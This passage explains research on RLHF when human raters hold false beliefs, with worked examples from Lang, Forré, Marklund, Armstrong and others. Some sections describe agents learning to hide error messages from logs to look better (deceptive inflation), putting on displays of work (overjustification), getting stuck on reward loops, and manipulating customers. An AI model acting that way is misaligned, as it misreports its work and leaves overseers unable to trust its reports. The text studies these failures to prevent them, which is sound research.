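The part of the effect that passes through the ratings is less certain than the total, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the ratings. A cautious person might rate the risk higher and also choose safer routes, without the rating causing the choice. The baseline measures help control for this but may not remove it entirely. The remaining effect of the instructions has several possible explanations. A single five-point question may have missed some of what people believed about the ground, or participants may have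 done what they thought the researchers wanted. To discourage this, the instructions described the ground without recommending a route. Shaheen and colleagues add that planning on dangerous ground may have felt harder.

The experiment also collected feedback without training a learner on it, but it is easy to calculate what a learner would infer on a simple map. Suppose a route passes one tile beside a hole, and a detour avoids that tile but adds four steps. Someone who thinks the ground is slippery expects to lose about a third of 100 points, or 33, by crossing the tile, so losing 4 points on the detour is worthwhile. If the ground is actually stable and the learner assumes everyone knows this, the person appears to give up 4 points to avoid a harmless tile. The learner will infer that the person dislikes being near edges, and will send the elf the long way round on other maps where the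 ground is stable.

People might correct such beliefs by watching the elf walk. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the elf near the edge, and so never see that the edge is safe.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A person can understand the world perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. Suppose a robot can cross a river by a narrow bridge in 10 steps or take a road in 20. It loses 1 point per step and 100 points if it falls off the bridge. A rater who thinks the robot never falls expects it to lose 10 points on the bridge and 20 on the road, and so prefers the bridge. A rater who thinks it falls one time in five expects it to lose about 30 points on the bridge, and so prefers the road. Both want the robot to arrive quickly and safely. But a learner that assumes both raters think the robot never falls will infer that the second rater dislikes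 bridges.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study this kind of belief in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. The usual models assume that a rater's preferences depend either on the rewards alone or on the rewards that would follow if the agent acted perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues instead let preferences depend on what the rater believes the agent can do.

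Dandekar and colleagues also ask which beliefs a rater should have. In their simulations, judging each action as if a perfect agent would follow it up often led to worse results. Training aims to produce an expert agent, but it may never do so. If a robot will always fall off a bridge one time in five, a rater who assumes it has perfect balance will teach it to use a bridge it can't cross safely.

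Their theory limits how much a rater's mistaken beliefs can cost. Under its assumptions, the loss in the agent's final performance is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ measures the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and the ideal ones, and γ is the discount factor in the return. The factor 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it allows for a loss at every step. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 10 times δ, and with γ at 0.99 it is 100 times δ. A small mismatch can therefore matter in a long task, although the formula gives only the worst case and the real loss may be much smaller.

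Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about what an agent can do, using a driving study in which they tried to change those beliefs. The change in beliefs affected preferences only slightly. They recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138, so the result may not carry over to everyone who might rate an AI system. The elf experiment found a much larger shift, but its instructions were blunt and described the ground, so the two studies don't show whether beliefs about the world generally matter more than beliefs about the agent.

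### Mistaking means for ends

Even a true belief can end up in the reward that the learner infers. The cooks want red tomatoes because red tomatoes are usually ripe. If a grower offers a variety that stays green when ripe, a learner that has recorded "red" as what the cooks value will reject it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables more, or may dislike them and eat them only for their health. An assistant should cook more vegetables for someone who enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream for someone who doesn't. An assistant that knows only what the person chose can't tell which to do.

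Marklund and colleagues show that this confusion can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though the learner rewards useful steps. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0 points, an intermediate step worth −1 point, and a goal worth M points. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε and takes the agent to the intermediate step, where it can stay or move on to the goal. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

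With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the intermediate step and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. If the learner wrongly gives the intermediate step a reward of 1 point because the person seems to like it, moving on appears to earn 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate step appears to earn 1 point per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

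The learner can make this mistake systematically. Suppose it shows the person pairs of clips that start in the same state and last for one move. The clips differ only in where they end, and the person prefers the one whose final state they think has better prospects. A learner that uses the simple model, which counts only the rewards inside each clip, has to explain this preference by the reward of the final state. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, enough to connect all the states, the learner treats the person's estimate of each state's prospects as that state's reward.

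In the numerical example, compared with the common state, the learned reward would be about 18.6 points higher for the intermediate step and about 19.8 points higher for the goal. The step would thus appear almost as valuable as the goal, and the agent could collect its reward without waiting. With longer clips, the learner would recover a mixture of rewards and prospects. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight mixture traps the agent in their example if M is large enough and ε small enough.

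The example is dangerous because the agent can't return to the goal often, but can stay indefinitely at a step that is useful but unrewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues recognise the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward it had learned from people was high for progress up the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

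Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as checking a lock, for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A learner trained on experts' choices between therapy transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient would stop coming and bring no further reward, so the system could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A developer who noticed this could add a rule against it, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

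The proofs assume that the person judges every state's prospects correctly. The person in the treasure example doesn't, so the same simple learner would reward the robot for standing at the left edge of the grid, which doesn't even help it reach the treasure.

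## When does knowing what a person believes determine what they want?

A learner could avoid mistaking beliefs for preferences if it knew what the person believed. If it knew that a cook's screen swapped red and green, it would not take the cook's pointing at green tomatoes as a sign that the cook likes them. But this knowledge isn't always enough. Lang and colleagues worked out when a learner that knows a person's beliefs can recover the person's values from unlimited feedback, and what it still can't learn in the other cases.

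### The belief matrix

They write the beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation the person might make and a column for each course of events that might lie behind it. Each entry is the probability that the person gives to those events after making that observation, so each row adds up to 1. If G is the list of true returns, the product B·G lists the return that the person expects from each observation, or its *score*. The person then follows the usual choice model, but compares scores instead of true returns:

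P(observation o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))))

Suppose each course of events is a single block passing the camera, and a red block is worth 2 points and a green block 0. One person trusts a screen that swaps the colours. Another has a black-and-white screen and thinks every block is equally likely to be red or green.

| Screen | Block | Belief that it is red | Belief that it is green | Score |
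|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps colours | Red | 0 | 1 | 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Swaps colours | Green | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 |
| Black and white | Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| Black and white | Green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

The swapping matrix turns the values 2 and 0 into the scores 0 and 2, and the learner can recover the values by multiplying the scores by the same matrix. With the black-and-white screen, both blocks score 1. They would also score 1 if green were worth 2 and red 0, or if each were worth 1, so the learner can know this person's beliefs perfectly and still not find out which colour they prefer, just as it couldn't undo a reporting rule that merged two colours.

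Most beliefs are less extreme. If the person gives each block's true colour a probability of q, the difference in value is multiplied by 2q − 1, as with the cooks. A learner that knows q can divide by 2q − 1 to recover the original difference, unless q is 1/2, which makes 2q − 1 zero. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan discusses this kind of correction with Emmons, one of the researchers behind the theory, who gives the example of a broken camera that swaps red and blue.

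### What ordinary RLHF learns from a hidden error

Ordinary RLHF doesn't use B, so it treats the score of an observation as the return of the events that produced it. Lang and colleagues proved that this makes training favour whatever behaviour looks best to the person. Their proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observation.

Their example of the hidden error message illustrates this with numbers. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The person dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so in this version a hidden failure subtracts one extra point. When the log mentions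 only the driver, the person thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

| After installing the driver | True return | What the log shows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| CUDA installation fails visibly | −4 | A success and an error | −4 |
| CUDA installation fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | One success | −2 |
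| Agent stops | 1 | One success | −2 |

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The agent's three plans then have these average returns:

| Plan | True average return | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best plan, but hiding them looks best, so ordinary RLHF leads to hiding them. A more suspicious person would prevent this. Let h be the probability that the person gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. That log then scores 1 − 6h, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure if h is below 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of h and different penalties for hiding errors, the agents switched plans exactly where the theory predicted.

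### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent can improve its score by making the person overestimate its work more, or by making them underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define one type of failure for each case by comparing the agent with one that follows the truly best plan.

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another agent if the person overestimates its return by more on average and its average score is higher. The agent that hides errors meets both conditions relative to an agent that logs them. The person overestimates its return by 1.5 points on average but doesn't overestimate the return of the agent that logs errors. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The agent might have discovered by trial and error that hiding errors gets better feedback, without any idea of what the person believes.

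In *overjustification*, the person underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but the true return is lower. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the person is 90 per cent sure that a log mentioning only the driver hides a failure. Stopping is the best plan, with a true return of 1, but it scores −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging any error scores −2.5, which is also its true return. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error proves to the person that the agent isn't hiding one.

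Emmons illustrates the two failures with childhood memories of being told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Taking a detour through the living room with a broom, so that parents trying to watch television would see the cleaning under way, was overjustification.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the plans that look best and the plans that are best are different. The reason is that, for any plan,

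average score − true average return = average overestimate − average underestimate

Replacing the best plan with the best-looking one raises the score and lowers the true return, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, so the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. If the overestimate has grown, this is deceptive inflation, because the score is also higher. If the underestimate has shrunk, this is overjustification, because the true return is also lower.

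A person can try to prevent deceptive inflation by being suspicious, but too much suspicion encourages overjustification. Filan compares overjustification to a tax on worrying about deception. Good judgement doesn't remove the problem, because the person may lack evidence. Emmons gives the example of a robot working in a room without a camera. Even if the person has a reasonable estimate of what usually happens there, that estimate is the same whether or not the robot has done the dishes. To prove that it has done them, the robot might bring out a clean porcelain plate and risk dropping it.

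### What stays ambiguous when the learner knows B

Suppose the learner now takes B into account and also knows b, the person's reliability. With unlimited comparisons, it can then work out the difference between any two scores. It can look for a list of returns that would produce those differences, but several lists may fit.

If H is another list that fits, B·H must equal B·G plus a constant. Apart from the constant, which doesn't affect the best plan, the difference between H and G must be a list that B turns into zeros. These lists form the *kernel* of B. For the black-and-white screen, the kernel includes the list "+1 for red, −1 for green", because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 for both blocks, so the learner could add a point to red and take one from green without changing any score. The swapping screen's kernel contains only the list of zeros.

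The learner can rule out some lists because a return is the sum of the rewards for the states along the way, and not every list can arise from such sums. The *ambiguity* is the set of lists in the kernel of B that can arise from rewards. Lang and colleagues proved that feedback determines the true return up to adding a constant and a list from the ambiguity. Feedback can't rule out any list in the ambiguity, because adding it to the true return would not change any of the person's choice probabilities.

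The restriction to sums of rewards can make a big difference. If two courses of events always look identical, there are fewer observations than courses of events, so the kernel of B contains a nonzero element. The rewards can still distinguish the two, as in another of Lang and colleagues' examples.

In this example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy is worth 5 points, and failing loses 1. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log that mentions only Python means the agent either stopped there or installed NumPy successfully. Suppose a person who sees this log is 90 per cent sure that the agent installed NumPy. They then score the log 4.5 points higher than Python alone is worth. The learner can find Python's value by comparing the scores of two other logs that show a failed NumPy installation,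 one with Python installed and one without. Subtracting that value from the score of the Python-only log leaves 4.5 points for a 90 per cent chance of NumPy, so NumPy must be worth 5.

The CUDA example has no such solution. If the installation succeeds, there is no error to hide, so the log is the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The learner can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If the person thinks they are equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 10 for each, but it fits equally well with −10 for success without the command and 30 for success with it. A learner that settled on −10 and 30 would train the agent to use the command, even with a correct model of the person's beliefs. Lang and colleagues also found a case where some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to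 worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

Emmons explains that, in general, a person's feedback reflects a mix of the outcomes they think possible, and the learner can work out the value of each outcome only if the proportions differ enough from one mix to another. Suppose the person thinks 90 per cent of the blocks in one crate are red and 60 per cent in another. If red is worth 2 and green 0, the crates score 1.8 and 1.2 per block. The extra 30 percentage points of red are worth 0.6, so replacing a green block with a red one is worth 2. If the person thinks both crates are 75 per cent red, both score 1.5, and the learner can't work out from comparing them how much more red is worth than green.

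Random noise in what the person sees can be less harmful than a missing detail. Lang and colleagues considered a person who sees noisy versions of events, updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't rule out any course of events beforehand. If the noise is reconstructible in van Rooyen and Williamson's sense, the person's choices determine the return up to a constant. This holds even if the learner knows what happened and how the noise works but not what the person saw each time.

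### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a learner that knew B. They gave both learners a simulated person's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of courses of events, then calculated the best plan under the rewards each had learned. A hidden CUDA failure again subtracted one extra point. In the NumPy tasks, the agent could also ask for a detailed log that would show a success, but the person disliked reading it, so the log subtracted one point.

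| Task and chance of success | What the person believes | Ordinary RLHF | Learner that knows B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that silence hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that silence hides a failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that silence means success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that silence means success | Install with a detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

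Ordinary RLHF failed all four tests, and the learner that knew B passed three. Within each test, each learner chose the same plan in all ten training runs. The learner that knew B failed the first test because some ambiguity about CUDA remained. The second test has the same ambiguity, so Lang and colleagues attribute its success there to luck. The theory predicts its success in both NumPy tests, because the feedback there leaves no ambiguity.

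In the third test, ordinary RLHF led the agent to exploit a person's optimism. The agent stopped, although installing NumPy quietly would have earned an average of 2 points more. Stopping looked better because the person was already fairly sure that NumPy was there, and an attempt to install it might have produced a visible error. In the fourth test, the person was sceptical, so the agent gave up a point to produce a log that proved its success.

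These tests show that the correction can work when the learner has the exact beliefs and choice probabilities of a simulated person. Getting either from real people would be much harder, especially since beliefs can vary from person to person.

### How small errors in B affect the result

Lang and colleagues also proved that a slightly wrong B need not ruin the inference. Suppose the ambiguity is zero, and the learner's version of B differs from the true one by at most ρ. The learner chooses the return H whose predicted scores come closest to the person's real ones. If ρ is small enough, then

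‖H − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where the vertical bars measure the overall size of a list. Q is a number that depends on the true B and on how rewards add up to returns, but not on the size of the learner's error. Halving the limit on that error therefore halves the limit on the error in the returns. The theorem also leads to a limit on how much the agent can lose by acting on the learned return.

Q can be very large when B almost merges two outcomes. Suppose red is again worth 2 points more than green, and the person gives a probability of 0.15 to each block's true colour. The red block's score minus the green block's is then −1.4. If the learner's estimate of the probability is 0.1, it divides by −0.8 and gets 1.75, which is close to 2. Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.48 and the learner's estimate is 0.53. The estimate is again off by 0.05, but the learner now divides a score difference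 of −0.08 by 0.06 and gets −1.33, which wrongly implies that the person prefers green. The second error is too large for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

### Beliefs about features

Even a simple task can unfold in an enormous number of ways, and nobody assigns a probability to each one. Lang and Forré therefore suppose that people think in terms of *features*, such as how scary a story is or whether a program has a security flaw. They describe the person with two tables and a list:

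- Λ (the Greek letter lambda) gives the true strength of each feature in each course of events.
- E gives the strength that the person believes each feature has in each observation.
- R gives the reward that the person places on one unit of each feature.

The return of a course of events is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by that feature's reward. The score of an observation is the same sum with the believed strengths. In matrix form,

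G = Λ·R

scores = E·R

The learner knows Λ and E but not R. It may also know that R belongs to a set V of allowed rewards. V has to be a vector subspace, which means that adding two allowed rewards, or multiplying one by any number, gives another allowed reward. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that the person can state each score as a number instead of only comparing observations.

Lang and Forré's theory includes the earlier theory that uses the matrix B as a special case. It also applies to people who see everything but misunderstand some of it, like the reader who approves a flawed proof.

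Several lists of rewards may produce the same scores, so the learner again faces an ambiguity, which is the set of possible differences between the true return and a return that fits the feedback. Lang and Forré proved that

ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E, the kernel of E, is the set of changes to the rewards that leave every score the same. Its intersection (∩) with V contains only the changes that are also in V, and Λ converts those into changes in the return.

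The proof has two steps. First, suppose R is the true list of rewards and another allowed list, S, produces the same scores, so E·S = E·R. Then E·(S − R) = 0, so S − R is in the kernel of E. It is also in V, because the difference between two allowed lists is also an allowed list. The two returns differ by Λ·S − Λ·R = Λ·(S − R), so every possible difference has the form in the formula.

Second, if a change D is in both V and the kernel of E, the list R + D is allowed. It produces the same scores as R because E·D = 0, so the feedback can't rule it out. Its return differs from the true one by Λ·D, so every difference in the formula is possible.

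Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ambiguity is zero. They proved that a model is complete if the true features of every course of events can be written as a weighted combination (possibly with negative weights) of the features that the person believes they observed. The true return is then the same combination of the person's scores. If V contains every list of rewards, this condition is also necessary.

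### Finding out what stories a child likes

In Lang and Forré's main example, a learner wants to create stories for a child called Alice. It knows that children care about four features and has Alice's scores for four stories. Alice's beliefs about these stories are accurate.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
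| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the strengths and score of story 2 gives a non-linear strength of 2, a moral strength of 2 and a score of 2. Story 4 has the same moral strength but one more unit of non-linear storytelling and a score of 4, so that unit must be worth 2. The two features in story 2 add up to 1, so moral lessons are worth −1. Story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness.

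The learner can now predict Alice's score for any new story whose features it knows. For example, if a story is scary and has none of the other features, its feature list equals story 3's list, minus three times story 2's, plus story 4's. The same combination of Alice's scores is 0 − 3 + 4 = 1, which is the value of scariness. Four stories are enough because every possible list of the four features is a combination of these stories' lists.

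Without story 3, the learner would have no evidence about scariness, since none of the other stories is scary. Any change to the reward for scariness would be in the kernel of E. The learner could still infer this reward with the right prior knowledge. Suppose it knows that a child who likes either scary stories or moral lessons dislikes the other to the same extent. V then contains only lists where these two rewards are opposites. The learner can infer from stories 2 and 4 that moral lessons are worth −1, so scariness must be worth 1.

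### A security flaw that the person misses

Another of Lang and Forré's examples uses the same numbers for a person who evaluates computer code. The features are now security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person sees blocks 2 to 5 in the following table. Block 5 has a security flaw that they don't notice.

| Code block | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
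|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, as the person sees it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, in reality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The person never believes they are looking at a security flaw, so their scores would be the same whether they hated or loved flaws. A learner with an exact model of the person's beliefs could therefore infer that flaws are good and train an agent to produce them.

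Showing the person block 1, where they do notice the flaw, solves the problem. Suppose they give block 5 a score of 3 and block 1 a score of −7. The person sees no difference between the blocks except the flaw, so the flaw is worth −10. The learner can then work out that block 5 is also worth −7, even though the person still hasn't noticed its flaw.

The learner needs to know that the person missed one flaw and saw the other. If it assumed the person had noticed both, it would have two identical blocks with scores of 3 and −7. The least-squares fit to both scores would then give the flaw a reward of −5, half the true penalty.

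The person can therefore often miss a feature without preventing the inference. But if the learner has no prior knowledge about the rewards, it can find out what a feature is worth only if the person sometimes believes the feature is present. The same requirement applies to every kind of problem that could occur in the agent's work.

### Belief model covering

So far the learner has known the person's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with the idea of *covering*. One belief model covers another if, for every allowed list of rewards in the second, the first has one that gives the same returns and scores.

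Suppose a person judges code by how risky it is, while the learner counts memory errors and password leaks separately. If risk is the sum of the two counts, both in reality and in the person's beliefs, the learner's model covers the person's. The learner can represent any attitude to risk by giving both flaws the same reward, so it doesn't need to know that the person thinks in terms of risk.

Lang and Forré proved that if a model is complete and covers the true model, any list of rewards it allows that fits the person's scores also gives the true return. Covering guarantees that at least one such list gives the true return, and completeness that all such lists give the same return, so they must all give the true one.

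A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and can leave more. If every program the person sees has as many memory errors as password leaks, the scores determine only the combined value of the two flaws. That is enough to find the value of risk, but a learner that allows each flaw to have a different reward can't predict the return of a program with only one.

Prior knowledge can remove this extra ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The person wants the hand to press the button and only cares whether the two are in the same square, next to each other or diagonally opposite. They see the grid from below, so they can tell left from right but can't see how far up the hand or the button is. The learner's model distinguishes all 16 combinations of positions.

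If the learner allows a different reward for pressing in each arrangement of hand and button, the person's scores don't fully determine the rewards. The learner could add a point to the reward for one arrangement and subtract a point from the reward for its upside-down mirror image without changing any score, because the person can't tell the two apart and thinks them equally likely. The ambiguity disappears if the learner requires equal rewards for arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. One possible view fits only presses with the hand diagonally opposite the button, so the score for that view then gives the reward for those presses. The learner can use that reward to work out the other two from views that fit more than one kind of arrangement. The restricted model still covers the person's model, because the person doesn't care about the grid's orientation either.

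The theorem requires the cover to be exact. Lang and Forré leave a version for approximate covers to future work, along with their proposal to build covering models from large neural networks. A learner also can't confirm that its model covers the person's by checking how well it fits the feedback. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are true can fit the scores from the colour-swapping screen perfectly, and its model is complete, but that model doesn't cover the person's.

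## Can a person's beliefs and preferences be learned together?

Lang and Forré's method needs a model of the person's beliefs before it can recover their preferences. If nobody can supply one, the learner has to infer both the beliefs and the preferences from the same feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without some further assumption, even for a learner that knows everything the person would ever do. Researchers have tried several such assumptions, with some success.

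### Why behaviour fits every preference

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person values, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes the person's beliefs, habits, biases and ability to reason. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete account of what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

The learner knows the policy π perfectly and knows how the world works. It can already predict every action, so further observation would add nothing. It has to infer p and R from π.

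Suppose a cook chooses between a red and a green tomato twice a day, and takes the red one in the morning and the green one in the evening. Here are five explanations.

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses | What the learner should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees well in the morning, swaps the colours in evening light | Red |
| Green | Swaps the colours in morning light, sees well in the evening | Green |
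| Red in the morning, green in the evening | Always picks the better tomato | Red, then green |
| Green in the morning, red in the evening | Always picks the worse tomato | Green, then red |
| Has no preference | Follows a habit | Either |

All five predict the same choices. Every possible reward fits those choices, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The second explanation is the first one reversed. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p, which responds to a reward as p would respond to its opposite. Giving −p the opposite reward reverses the reward twice, so

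(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p is perfectly rational, −p always does the worst thing for its own reward. Someone who plays perfect chess to win makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose but always picks the move that least serves that goal. The same symmetry made an accurate reporter indistinguishable from an inverter, but an anchor item is harder to find for preferences because nobody can look up what a person wants.

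The learner can't rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously either. Suppose each colour is worth between −1 and 1 point to the cook. If the learner serves red when red is worth −1 and green is worth 1, it loses 2 points compared with serving green. Tossing a coin to choose the colour limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem for the general result that, whatever the learner does, there is a reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

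### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference gives a learner no reason to reject the explanation that a cook always picks the worse tomato, even though it sounds contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and its reward. Their argument has four steps.

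First, running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A program for any explanation that fits therefore needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

Second, some explanations come very close to this minimum. A programmer can start with the shortest program for the policy and add a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, plus a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, the person is perfectly rational. Changing the 1 to −1 and "highest" to "lowest" makes them perfectly anti-rational. An explanation in which the reward is always zero and the planner ignores it and follows the policy is just as short.

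Third, the explanation most people would accept needs a longer program, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and how badly. For each situation, Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reward of the person's action with that of the best action available. In the three short explanations, the gap between the two rewards is the same in every situation. For a real person, it varies in a complicated way with their biases and mistakes. This step assumes no short program can compute those gaps from the policy, and the argument would fail if one could.

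Finally, reversing the sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. Even a learner that somehow ruled out the very short explanations would have little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the reversed one.

A common way to build Occam's razor into a learner is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its program. If describing the cook's trouble with evening light takes 100 more bits than assuming the cook always gets what they want, the correct explanation starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Watching the cook can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

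The argument's weakest point is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and add that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. But to pick a language because it makes the right explanation short, a designer would already need to know which explanation is right.

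### What the result rules out

The theorem applies when the learner is meant to do better than the person, for instance by serving the cook the right tomato in the evening. It doesn't prevent a learner from predicting or imitating the person.

Asking the person doesn't solve the problem either, because everything they say is part of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a spelling bee contestant who gets a word wrong, says "I'm such an idiot", blushes and looks at the floor. Almost anyone would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But these reactions are also behaviour, and they fit a contestant who wanted to fail just as well if the planner is strange enough.

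People reach the obvious conclusion because they assume that shame is a sign that someone failed to get what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one that distinguishes between explanations that predict the same behaviour. It can't be learned from observation, but a few such assumptions might be enough, since people often agree about which of their own and other people's actions are irrational. Simplicity then becomes useful again, because it is simpler to assume that most displays of shame mean the same thing than to interpret each one separately. The assumption still needs care, because a learner that treated shame as bad in itself might try to stop people feeling it.

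The ambiguity is more dangerous if the learner can influence the person. An advertiser might manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it. Suppose the best honest service is worth 10 points to a customer. A system could instead manipulate the customer into craving something cheap that is really worth only 5 points. If the system assigns a 2 per cent probability to the craving revealing a genuine preference worth 1,000 points, manipulation has an expected value of 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9 points, so the system would choose it over the honest service.

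Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, argue that the impossibility result applies only when the way the person reasons is itself unknown. If the learner knows that the person chooses sensibly given their beliefs, it can rule out the cook who always picks the worse tomato and the cook who follows a habit, and only has to find a reward and a set of beliefs. They acknowledge that several combinations may still fit the person's choices, as with the cook who likes red and sees the colours swapped and the cook who likes green and sees them correctly.

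### Assuming a list of possible biases

A learner can start with a list of mistakes that people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their simulated people could have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open, and could give too much weight to immediate pleasures. The learner used Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

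Economists often describe impatience by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of R after a delay of d is worth

R / (1 + kd)

where k measures the person's impatience. Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 20 points and a doughnut is worth 9. The café is six minutes' walk away. One doughnut shop is three minutes away in another direction, and a second is on the way to the café, four minutes from the start.

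| Where the person is | Café | Doughnut shop on the way | Doughnut shop in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20/7 = 2.9 | 9/5 = 1.8 | 9/4 = 2.3 |
| Outside the shop on the way | 20/3 = 6.7 | 9 | Below 2.3 |

The person sets out for the café because it looks best at the start, but four minutes later, outside a doughnut shop, a doughnut looks better. A learner that assumed consistent choices would conclude that this person prefers doughnuts, but would struggle to explain why they had passed up a nearer one. Allowing for hyperbolic discounting lets the learner explain the whole walk as a trip to the café cut short by temptation. Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which would be further evidence of the same bias.

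As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Evans and colleagues showed that repeated systematic mistakes mislead a model that allows only for random ones, because a mistake someone makes every day looks like a preference. Evans and colleagues also gave people the same observations as their learner, and found that people also attributed the choices to systematic mistakes. This supports the idea that people share normative assumptions, but doesn't prove that those assumptions are right. The method can't identify a bias that nobody has included in its list.

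### Using tasks with known goals

If the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks, it can use those tasks to find out what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine took this approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assumed that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it, and that clumsy behaviour comes from false beliefs about what their actions do.

Suppose a researcher asks someone to steer a robot to the top of a screen, and the person keeps pressing the button that moves it down. If they are trying to reach the top, they must think the buttons are reversed. When they later press "down" in a task whose goal the learner doesn't know, the learner can infer that they want the robot to go up. The learner can also help by replacing each command with the one that will do what the person expects.

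Reddy and colleagues tested their method in simulations and with 12 people who steered a spacecraft in the video game *Lunar Lander*. The learner estimated how each player thought the craft would respond and used that estimate to adjust the player's commands. The players landed more successfully with this help.

The known goals serve as anchor items, but they work only if the player accepts them. A player who enjoyed crashing would look like one with false beliefs about the controls. The player's beliefs about the controls must also stay the same across tasks, although practice may well change them.

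### Inferring beliefs and preferences from ratings

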